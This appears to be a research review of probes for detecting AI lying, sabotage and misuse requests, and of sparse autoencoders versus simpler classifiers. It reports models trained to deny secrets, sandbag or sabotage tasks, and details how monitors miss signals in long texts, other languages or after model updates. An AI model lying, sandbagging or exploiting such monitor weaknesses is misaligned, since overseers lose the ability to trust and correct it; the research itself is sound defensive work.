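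*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies the same problem in probes trained only on situations where the model is expected to tell the truth. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the probe may have learned to recognise either one. The two differ only when somebody tells the model to lie. More training data of the same kind can't solve this. The researcher needs examples of both true and false answers, including prescribed and unprescribed cases of each.

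### Where probes fail on Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in November 2025, tests probes on a wider range of lies. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. The lies differ in what the belief is about and in the reason for lying. Some come from prompts and others from further training of four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. One trained model treats the user as having a particular gender but denies knowing it. Another does worse on reading questions when the prompt contains certain phrases.

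Both the Goldowsky-Dill probe and an older detector, which uses the model's answers to unrelated questions, performed close to chance in many of these settings. Uncertainty about the labels makes this result weaker evidence against the probes. In one setting, the benchmark counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous biology or chemistry correctly under harmless phrasings but gives a different answer when the question sounds harmful.

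Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama responses, and it disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A wrong key doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, since lying depends on what Llama believes. But a model is more likely to change its answer on a doubtful question, and here every such change counts as a lie. That could explain why the disagreement is so much higher for the responses labelled lies. An outsider could ask Llama each question 20 times under harmless phrasings, discard the questions it answers inconsistently, and see whether the probes do any better on the rest.

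### The argument that present examples can't settle it

Better answer keys would not satisfy Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Chughtai was also an author of the Goldowsky-Dill study. Their argument has four premises:

1. To measure a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. The deception that matters most is strategic, which means a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A correct label therefore depends on what the model believes and intends.
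3. In practice, labels come from instructions or behaviour. The model had orders to lie, or it contradicted an answer it gave elsewhere.
4. The same behaviour can also come from a reflex, from role-play or from a changed belief.

If all four are true, a probe's score on existing examples, high or low, doesn't show whether it would catch strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it adapts when the owner is visibly sceptical. Similar experiments are possible with language models, but the results are harder to interpret. We can usually guess what an animal wants and work out from its actions what it believes, but we are unsure of both for a language model, and a chat model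 takes few actions apart from the statements in question.

The argument looks different for a model told to lie, a model playing a character and a model that is mistaken.

A model told to name the wrong capital of France presumably still knows the right one, since it gives the right answer without that instruction. It is lying by the definition in *Liars' Bench*. Whether it intends to deceive is less clear, because the person who gave the instruction expects a false answer. In an early version of the benchmark's harmful-question setting, the user said that a correct answer would complete a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

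Role-play makes the deception label even less reliable. MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene in which it snaps to attention and keeps its voice steady, which suggests it treated the prompt as a fiction exercise. When asked who had likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test for the Goldowsky-Dill probe also assigns the model a character, so the same doubt applies.

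Whether a probe detects deception also depends on how a lie is defined. When a model plays a character such as a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, because a false claim can harm users whatever the model's reasons. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs instead will fail their test, but someone who wants to detect intent might prefer it.

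We can mistake a model's false belief for a lie if we label statements as lies whenever they contradict what the model says elsewhere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it claimed to be Qwen. This looks like a lie because Gemini doesn't say it without the prompt. But the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas when they had told it to pretend to be Qwen, "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough. They conclude that the plain version of the prompt probably changed the model's belief. The experiment doesn't entirely rule out that Gemini instead follows plausible system prompts more persistently than obvious games.

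The argument is most convincing about intent. How well it applies to belief depends on the subject. If a model states the same simple fact in many neutral contexts, we can reasonably say it believes that fact, and an order to lie is unlikely to change the belief. Lies about facts are therefore much easier to label than lies about goals or identity, although lies about goals or identity are more relevant to safety.

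The second premise is also unnecessary for some purposes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful auditing tool among several. The weak hope requires only that a probe help catch harmful behaviour, which researchers can label without knowing what the model believed.

### Models with beliefs that researchers have checked

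Cooney and colleagues nevertheless tried to meet the stricter standard. They trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each one mentions a secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its final answer. For example, one model's reasoning mentions that the user is a woman, but its final answer denies having that information when asked.

They tested whether the belief was more than a memorised denial by giving the models tasks that relied on it indirectly. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, this model used the feminine form of the verb. The versions built on the newer Qwen model behaved as intended in 78% of cases on such tasks, compared with 49% for the corresponding *Liars' Bench* model, which assumes the user is male.

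The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours that model because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Verifying a lie requires some way to detect what the model believes, so a set of verified lies always excludes the best-hidden ones.

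Part of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's failure comes from its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold taken from ordinary conversations was in the wrong place. The probe also failed when the researchers gave the model the gender secret in a prompt instead of through training, which suggests that it has difficulty with this kind of lie in either case. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so training seems to have weakened that probe.

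The most encouraging evidence for the weak hope comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes on AI agents that sabotage their work. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, or the agent itself when asked to monitor its own behavior. A further experiment used models' answers to exam questions to establish what they believed, pressed the models to change those answers, and tested whether probes could tell if the new answers matched the beliefs. Labeling deception this way is better than relying on instructions alone, but it assumes the pressure didn't change what the models believed.

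### Control tasks and causal tests

Even with perfect labels, a probe might achieve its score by memorising. A control task tests whether this is possible by training a second probe on random labels. Those labels have to belong to something that recurs in the test data, or no probe could predict them. For example, Cooney and colleagues' set of prompted lies uses 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. A researcher could divide the 128 prompts at random into two groups, train a probe to tell the groups apart, and test it on new questions with the same prompts. If the original probe detected lying with 92% accuracy and the second probe identified the random groups with 90% accuracy, the original might just be recognising individual prompts. Testing both probes on unseen prompts would then show how much of the original's accuracy remains, while the second probe's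 accuracy should fall to chance. A control task does not rule out a confounder such as compliance, because compliance is a real property of the activations and not an arbitrary label. Ruling it out requires examples in which compliance and truth conflict.

Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing, the deletion of the probe's direction, can test that. The researcher measures how the lie's lead over the truth changes:

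$$\Delta = m(h) - m(\tilde h), \qquad m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{false answer}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{true answer}),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the activation after the deletion. A large $\Delta$ means that the deletion made the model more truthful. This alone would not show that the direction represents deception. A model with orders to lie lies because it is obedient, so deleting a direction for obedience would also make it truthful. The same deletion should therefore be tried on a harmless instruction, such as putting the answer in square brackets. If the model stops lying but still uses the brackets, and deleting random directions changes neither, the direction has something more specific to do with lying.

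If $\Delta$ is small, the researcher should train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still detects the lies, other directions also carry the information, and the researcher should delete the new probe's direction too and train another. Once no new probe succeeds, a model that still lies is probably not using anything a linear probe can read.

A probe can be a useful monitor even if the model does not use the signal the probe reads. Smith and colleagues note that a deception signal may be a byproduct, as stress is in a human liar. But further training could remove a byproduct without stopping the lies, so a monitor that relies on such a signal needs rechecking after every change to the model.

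### Studies that need more care than computing power

**Testing the new probe on verified lies.** von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe on characters and confounders, but not on models trained to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues have released such models, so the probe could be tested on those. The 16-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 GB and fit on one H100, and training the probe requires only a few thousand short statements. An AUROC well above the earlier probes' 0.75 would suggest that removing confounders from the training data also helps detect lies that models have been trained to tell. A score of 0.75 or less would suggest that those lies are hard to detect for some other reason.

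von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant itself answered wrongly, so their results don't show how a probe scores a sincere error. A contributor could collect 300 questions to which a small model always gives the same wrong answer, then show the model both that answer and the right one. A probe that detects belief should rate the wrong answer as the honest one. If it rates the right answer as honest instead, it is responding to something other than the belief the model expresses.

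**Replication across models.** *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes more targeted training pairs, but their effect varies by model. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on them, its balanced accuracy on prompted lies rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B. Across all 32 models they compared, the median fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The choice of model also matters when building new model organisms. Llama 3.3 70B, the usual choice, falsely reported having four hidden habits in 17.5% to 20% of questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

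Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test a deception probe without having to label which statements are lies. Two copies of a model play a game in which lying helps, and one copy sees the probe's readings. Without the readings, each copy should win half the time. Over 400 games the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% or more for the copy with the readings would be fair evidence that they help. The probe could still succeed by recognising which role a player has, so it should be trained on one game and tested on another. The test also requires models that can lie well, and present models may lie too badly without private written reasoning.

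## Do probes keep working on new kinds of input?

After a company deploys a probe, users may send messages that are much longer than the training examples or in a different language, and the company may replace the model whose activations the probe reads. Researchers call these differences distribution shift. They matter most for misuse probes, which detect requests such as help with a cyberattack, because Google already runs these probes on messages to Gemini.

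### Why laboratories want probes

A linear probe uses activations that the model already computes to answer. For each token, a probe on Qwen3-8B multiplies each of 4,096 activations by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 8,000 operations. The model itself needs about 16 billion operations per token, two for each parameter, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in two million. Running a second copy of the model on the same message would roughly double the computation.

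According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's earlier misuse filter, which used separate language models, added 23.7% to its computing costs, while the newer system adds about 1%. In the newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team would like to use probes the same way to detect scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

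*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic comparing probes with separate classifiers. The researchers trained both on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. The weakest probe averaged its readings over all tokens. It did worse than the smallest classifier, which takes 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model.

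Two other probes did better, with performance between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. One keeps a running average over recent tokens and outputs its highest value. The other appends a question about biological harm to the message and reads the activation at the last token. Anthropic keeps the exact amounts of compute confidential, but the researchers give illustrative figures of 0.1% of the main model's compute for the running-average probe and 3% for the probe with the added question.

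If a probe costs $C_1$ and passes a share $f$ of harmless messages to a classifier that costs $C_2$, the cost per harmless message is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and passes 5% of harmless messages to a classifier that uses as much as the main model, the two together use 5.1% as much on harmless messages. In the Anthropic tests, pipelines of this kind used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything, without a significant loss of performance.

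### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that 100 of a million responses are bad, and that a probe catches 95% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It raises 95 true alarms. It also raises 9,999 false ones, which is 1% of the 999,900 good responses. Only 0.94% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of responses is bad, the probe catches a share $r$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

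$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A company that blocked every flagged response would mostly block good ones. The probe is still useful as a first filter, because a slower classifier then has to check only the 10,094 flagged responses, about 1% of the traffic. If that classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The two probably make some of the same mistakes, so the actual result would be worse.

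Even when a system refuses very few messages, most of those refusals may be mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 500 messages in a million. If 100 of those million messages were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, about four in five refusals would be wrong. Outsiders can't calculate the true share of wrong refusals because they don't know how often users send harmful messages.

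### A short signal in a long text

A probe produces one reading $s_t$ for each token, so scoring a whole text requires a rule for combining the readings. Suppose one token in a text of 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0. The maximum is 10, but the average is only 0.01. Lowering the threshold for the average to 0.005 would also flag many ordinary texts, because their tokens do not all score exactly 0. If their readings vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 1,000 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.03, three times the 0.01 that the high-scoring token adds.

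Taking the maximum probe score across tokens keeps the signal, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has a second weight vector $q$ and computes a weighted average,

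$$f = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q^\top h_u}}.$$

Suppose that $q^\top h_t$ is 7 for the important token and 0 for the rest. Since $e^7$ is about 1,097, the important token gets 52% of the weight among 999 other tokens, but only 0.12% in a text of 900,000 tokens. The probe's output falls from 5.2 to 0.012. A probe trained on short texts can therefore lose the signal in long ones.

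A compromise is to average scores within a sliding window of, say, ten tokens and take the highest average. If the other tokens score 0, a single token scoring 10 raises a window's average to only 1, while ten such tokens in a row raise it to 10.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested all these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google DeepMind. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their usual training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long. The long test prompts included code from whole repositories, and the ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. False alarms in the table are those on ordinary requests unrelated to security.

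| Classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
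| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the readings. The probe that averages them missed nearly every long attack, while the one that uses a running average caught nearly all of them, so the activations did contain the signal. Poor training may have weakened both linear probes in the table, but it can't explain the difference between them. In a replication on Gemma-2-9B, the group's own linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, which suggests that its training settings did not suit linear probes.

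Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer all fit in the processors' memory. The windowed probe had nearly the same error rates without training on any long prompts.

The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such conversations.

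An overall score can hide failures like these. Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack (fifty times in an earlier version). With those weights, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks tied for third place.

The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The windowed probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The researchers estimated that it cost roughly 2% as much as running Flash on every prompt. This is less than 8%, perhaps because the prompts passed to Flash were shorter than average.

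### When better data matters more than design

Better training data helped more than changing the probe in a study of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. Two of them did the work in the MATS mentoring programme.

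Most earlier researchers had used short trivia answers, which are easy to mark right or wrong. Obeso and colleagues instead asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for every name, date and citation in the answers and marked each one as supported or not. The researchers used these results to label each token, and trained a linear probe to predict the labels.

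On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. Training a small add-on to the language model along with the probe raised the probe's score to 0.90.

The comparison of training data used Llama-3.1-8B. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. The probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on trivia. In the same model, the small add-on improved a linear probe's score by only 0.04.

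Design mattered more for Gemini, perhaps because a harmful request looks much the same in short and long texts, so the probe mainly needs a better way to combine its readings. A long answer, however, mixes true and false details about many subjects, and trivia may not include examples of everything the probe has to detect there. This explanation is untested, but it fits the Gemini probes' trouble with attacks spread over several turns, where the signal itself differs from the training data.

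Better labels might improve the hallucination probe further. A human checker agreed with 84% of Claude's labels in a sample of 50. On text with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. The best probes caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers at a 10% false-positive rate, which the researchers consider too unreliable for practical use.

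### Changes of language, format and model version

The Goldowsky-Dill probe failed on models trained to keep a secret partly because its threshold was wrong. Setting a new threshold solves most of the problem when only the threshold is wrong, but it doesn't help if a probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that updating the model can shift scores without disturbing the ranking. They trained a probe for harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and left both unchanged when they updated the model. Across 18 comparisons based on 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000 in the example of a million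 responses. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed these changes.

A probe's false-positive rate can rise even when its ranking of prompts stays the same. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate to about 15% without changing the ranking. In nine of the comparisons, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold. This returned the rate to within about 4% of its target without any new labels.

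A change of language can cause the more serious failure. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an earlier study of 23 languages by Aziz and colleagues. In that study, a direction for harmfulness separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in languages with little training data as in English, and Aziz and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the threshold. Balani and Panda suspected that the harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones because they looked nothing like them.

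One study trained a probe on English prompts to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested it on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. The study then tested the probe on XSTest, a public dataset that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with harmful counterparts. AUROC was still 0.993 in French, but it fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56, close to chance, in Amharic. Results were similar on a second model.

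Poor translation probably contributed to the Amharic result, since Amharic had the worst translation score. It does not explain the Telugu result, because AUROC fell ten times as much for Telugu as for Vietnamese at about the same translation quality. Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness itself degrades. But they trained their probes only on English, so the model may represent harmfulness equally well in Telugu along a different direction. In one place, the preprint describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests, so anyone repeating the study should check the labels first.

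Sometimes a probe fails on a new format because it learned to detect the format itself. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. When prompts from real use were written in the style of a benchmark, standard probes classified more than 94% of them as tests. Probes learned to distinguish the contexts when they were trained on pairs in which format and context varied separately.

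Some probes keep working after some changes in input. The hallucination probe did as well on medical questions from a dataset it had not seen as on new questions like those in its training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when a model confuses which fact belongs to which person or thing. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of facts to keep apart. When they made two changes at once, the probe still did better in five of the six.

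### What outsiders can test, and what needs real traffic

An outsider can test the pooling results on a harmless property such as rudeness. They would train probes on short messages, then insert one insulting sentence into polite texts of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each length needs about 200 texts with the insult and 1,000 without. The second group is larger because a 1% false-positive rate would produce only about two false alarms in 200 texts. Processing these 49 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model should take a few hours on one H100. If the windowed probe's false alarms rose with length as fast as those of the plain maximum, its success on Gemini would probably depend on something particular to that model or task.

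The language study takes even less compute to extend, since Balani and Panda needed only a single T4, an older data-centre GPU. A contributor could ask native speakers to correct the 450 Telugu prompts, then train a new probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the new probe succeeded where the English one failed, that would mean the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests in Telugu. If both failed, that would support Balani and Panda's conclusion.

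Contributors can also use public datasets to test whether a probe works on another model. For example, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation relative to a set of reference examples and evaluates the resulting probes on public trivia, safety and mathematics datasets. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) uses public models to test whether small numerical differences between runs of the same model change a probe's scores. Obeso and colleagues have released their labelled answers, and a probe for one model can learn almost as well from another model's answers as from that model's own. A contributor can therefore train a hallucination probe for a new model without paying for the web searches again.

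Experiments on open models can't show how often a deployed probe is right, because that depends on how rare bad requests are and how harmless users write, and both may change from month to month. Outsiders can use public conversations such as WildChat to estimate the false-positive rate. For half of all alarms to be right in the example of a million responses, that rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. An outsider would need about 31,600 harmless conversations without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Even then, the result might not hold for a particular company's users. Anthropic tested its newer system by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything, which only the company that receives the messages can do.

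## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects, and it may fail when users write in a new language or format. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would help with both problems. If each latent matched one concept, a researcher could build a classifier from only the few relevant latents. The classifier would need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns. A single latent should also make a cleaner steering vector than a difference of means. Because nobody chooses the latents in advance, some might reveal things nobody had thought to look for.

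In tests, sparse autoencoders have mostly failed to beat simpler methods for classification and steering. *AxBench* found that even simple baselines steered models better than autoencoders did. The evidence on discovery is more favourable, although the autoencoders were often compared with weak methods.

### What reconstruction leaves out

Researchers used to compare autoencoders mainly by sparsity, the average number of active latents, and by how well they rebuild activations. The usual measure of the second is explained variance,

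$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}h\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Neither number tells us whether a particular concept has survived. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests made up 0.5% of the variance, an autoencoder could lose it completely and still score 0.995.

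Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this gap on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some far more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

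Differences in how often features occur explain most of this. In this setup, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An autoencoder that ignores the rare half therefore loses almost no reconstruction accuracy. This is a problem for safety work, where the concepts of interest may be rare.

### Probing 113 datasets

A better test is whether an autoencoder helps with a task that people already care about. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied this test to probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a MATS project. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, and they repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

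To build an SAE probe, they passed the training activations through a public autoencoder and compared each latent's average value in the two classes. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations.

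With this many methods, some SAE probe will come first on some datasets by luck. The researchers therefore picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and scored only that method on the test data. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes included. The difference between the two scores is what a practitioner would gain from having the autoencoder.

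With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This is unsurprising, since a probe with enough examples has little to gain from an SAE. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
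| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with test texts altered, for example by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

With label noise or distribution shift, validation performance would have been a poor predictor of test performance, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

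A latent's label can mislead, as one failure under distribution shift shows. A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one at all. The latent was tied to the English words rather than to the concept its label suggests.

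### Gains that disappeared against better baselines

An earlier Anthropic study had found that SAE probes had a small advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Its probes used each latent's highest value across the text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of datasets where SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this comparison was unfair because the baselines still used only the last token. Adding an attention probe to the baselines reduced the share to 8.7%.

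The baseline in the Anthropic study had also used the whole text, but it took the highest value of each raw activation entry across tokens. A concept is usually spread over many entries, and their highest values may come from different tokens, so the result may not describe any one point in the text. This baseline worked poorly in the tests on 60 datasets.

Autoencoders also seemed good at finding faults in datasets, but the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression picked out the same kind of labeling mistake in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

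The latent still did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones, because the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences when the researchers scored them against the majority vote.

*Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly fooled the researchers at first. The advantage vanished once they had looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". The post also notes that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, since even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a linear probe only a little.

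### Google DeepMind's failed prediction

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B, including requests with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. They tested the probes on different jailbreaks from the ones used in training. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one that asks only how many words a dangerous request contains.

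They had predicted that a probe built from a few latents would do better on new jailbreaks, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations did better and was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.99 even on the new jailbreaks. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

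This is partly because the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar test data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. The reconstructions would have seemed good enough to anyone who checked only the familiar data.

The team could not tell what else had gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so using only a few latents would not protect against them. The team was no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task.

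It made autoencoders a lower priority and later called its reliance on reconstruction scores a significant tactical error. It now thinks that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset for it, and that autoencoders are more useful for finding the unexpected.

The jailbreak project had one success of that kind. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. The negative result is therefore a little unfair to autoencoders, although simpler methods might have found the same flaw in the data.

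### Random and untrained dictionaries

Comparing an autoencoder with a linear probe shows which is the better tool, but not whether the autoencoder's score reflects anything it learned. To test that, researchers can replace part of the autoencoder with random numbers and see how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, a high score is poor evidence that training has found the model's concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues did this with autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the rest. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing test replaces the latents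 for one city with those for another. For example, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
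| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, so with a single latent the fully trained autoencoder is 0.22 above chance and the one with a random decoder is 0.19 above it. In both cases the latent was chosen from 73,728, and a few of those were likely to match almost any label fairly well by accident.

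No single random version does as well as the trained autoencoder throughout, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match the trained ones is too strong. The version with a random decoder comes closest on probing with one latent, and the version whose decoder is kept near its starting values comes closest on editing. Across all the models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

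The random versions could also learn more than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a latent can move a long way towards a real feature without breaking the rule. The experiment is good evidence that these tests are easy to pass, but weaker evidence that the trained autoencoders had learned little.

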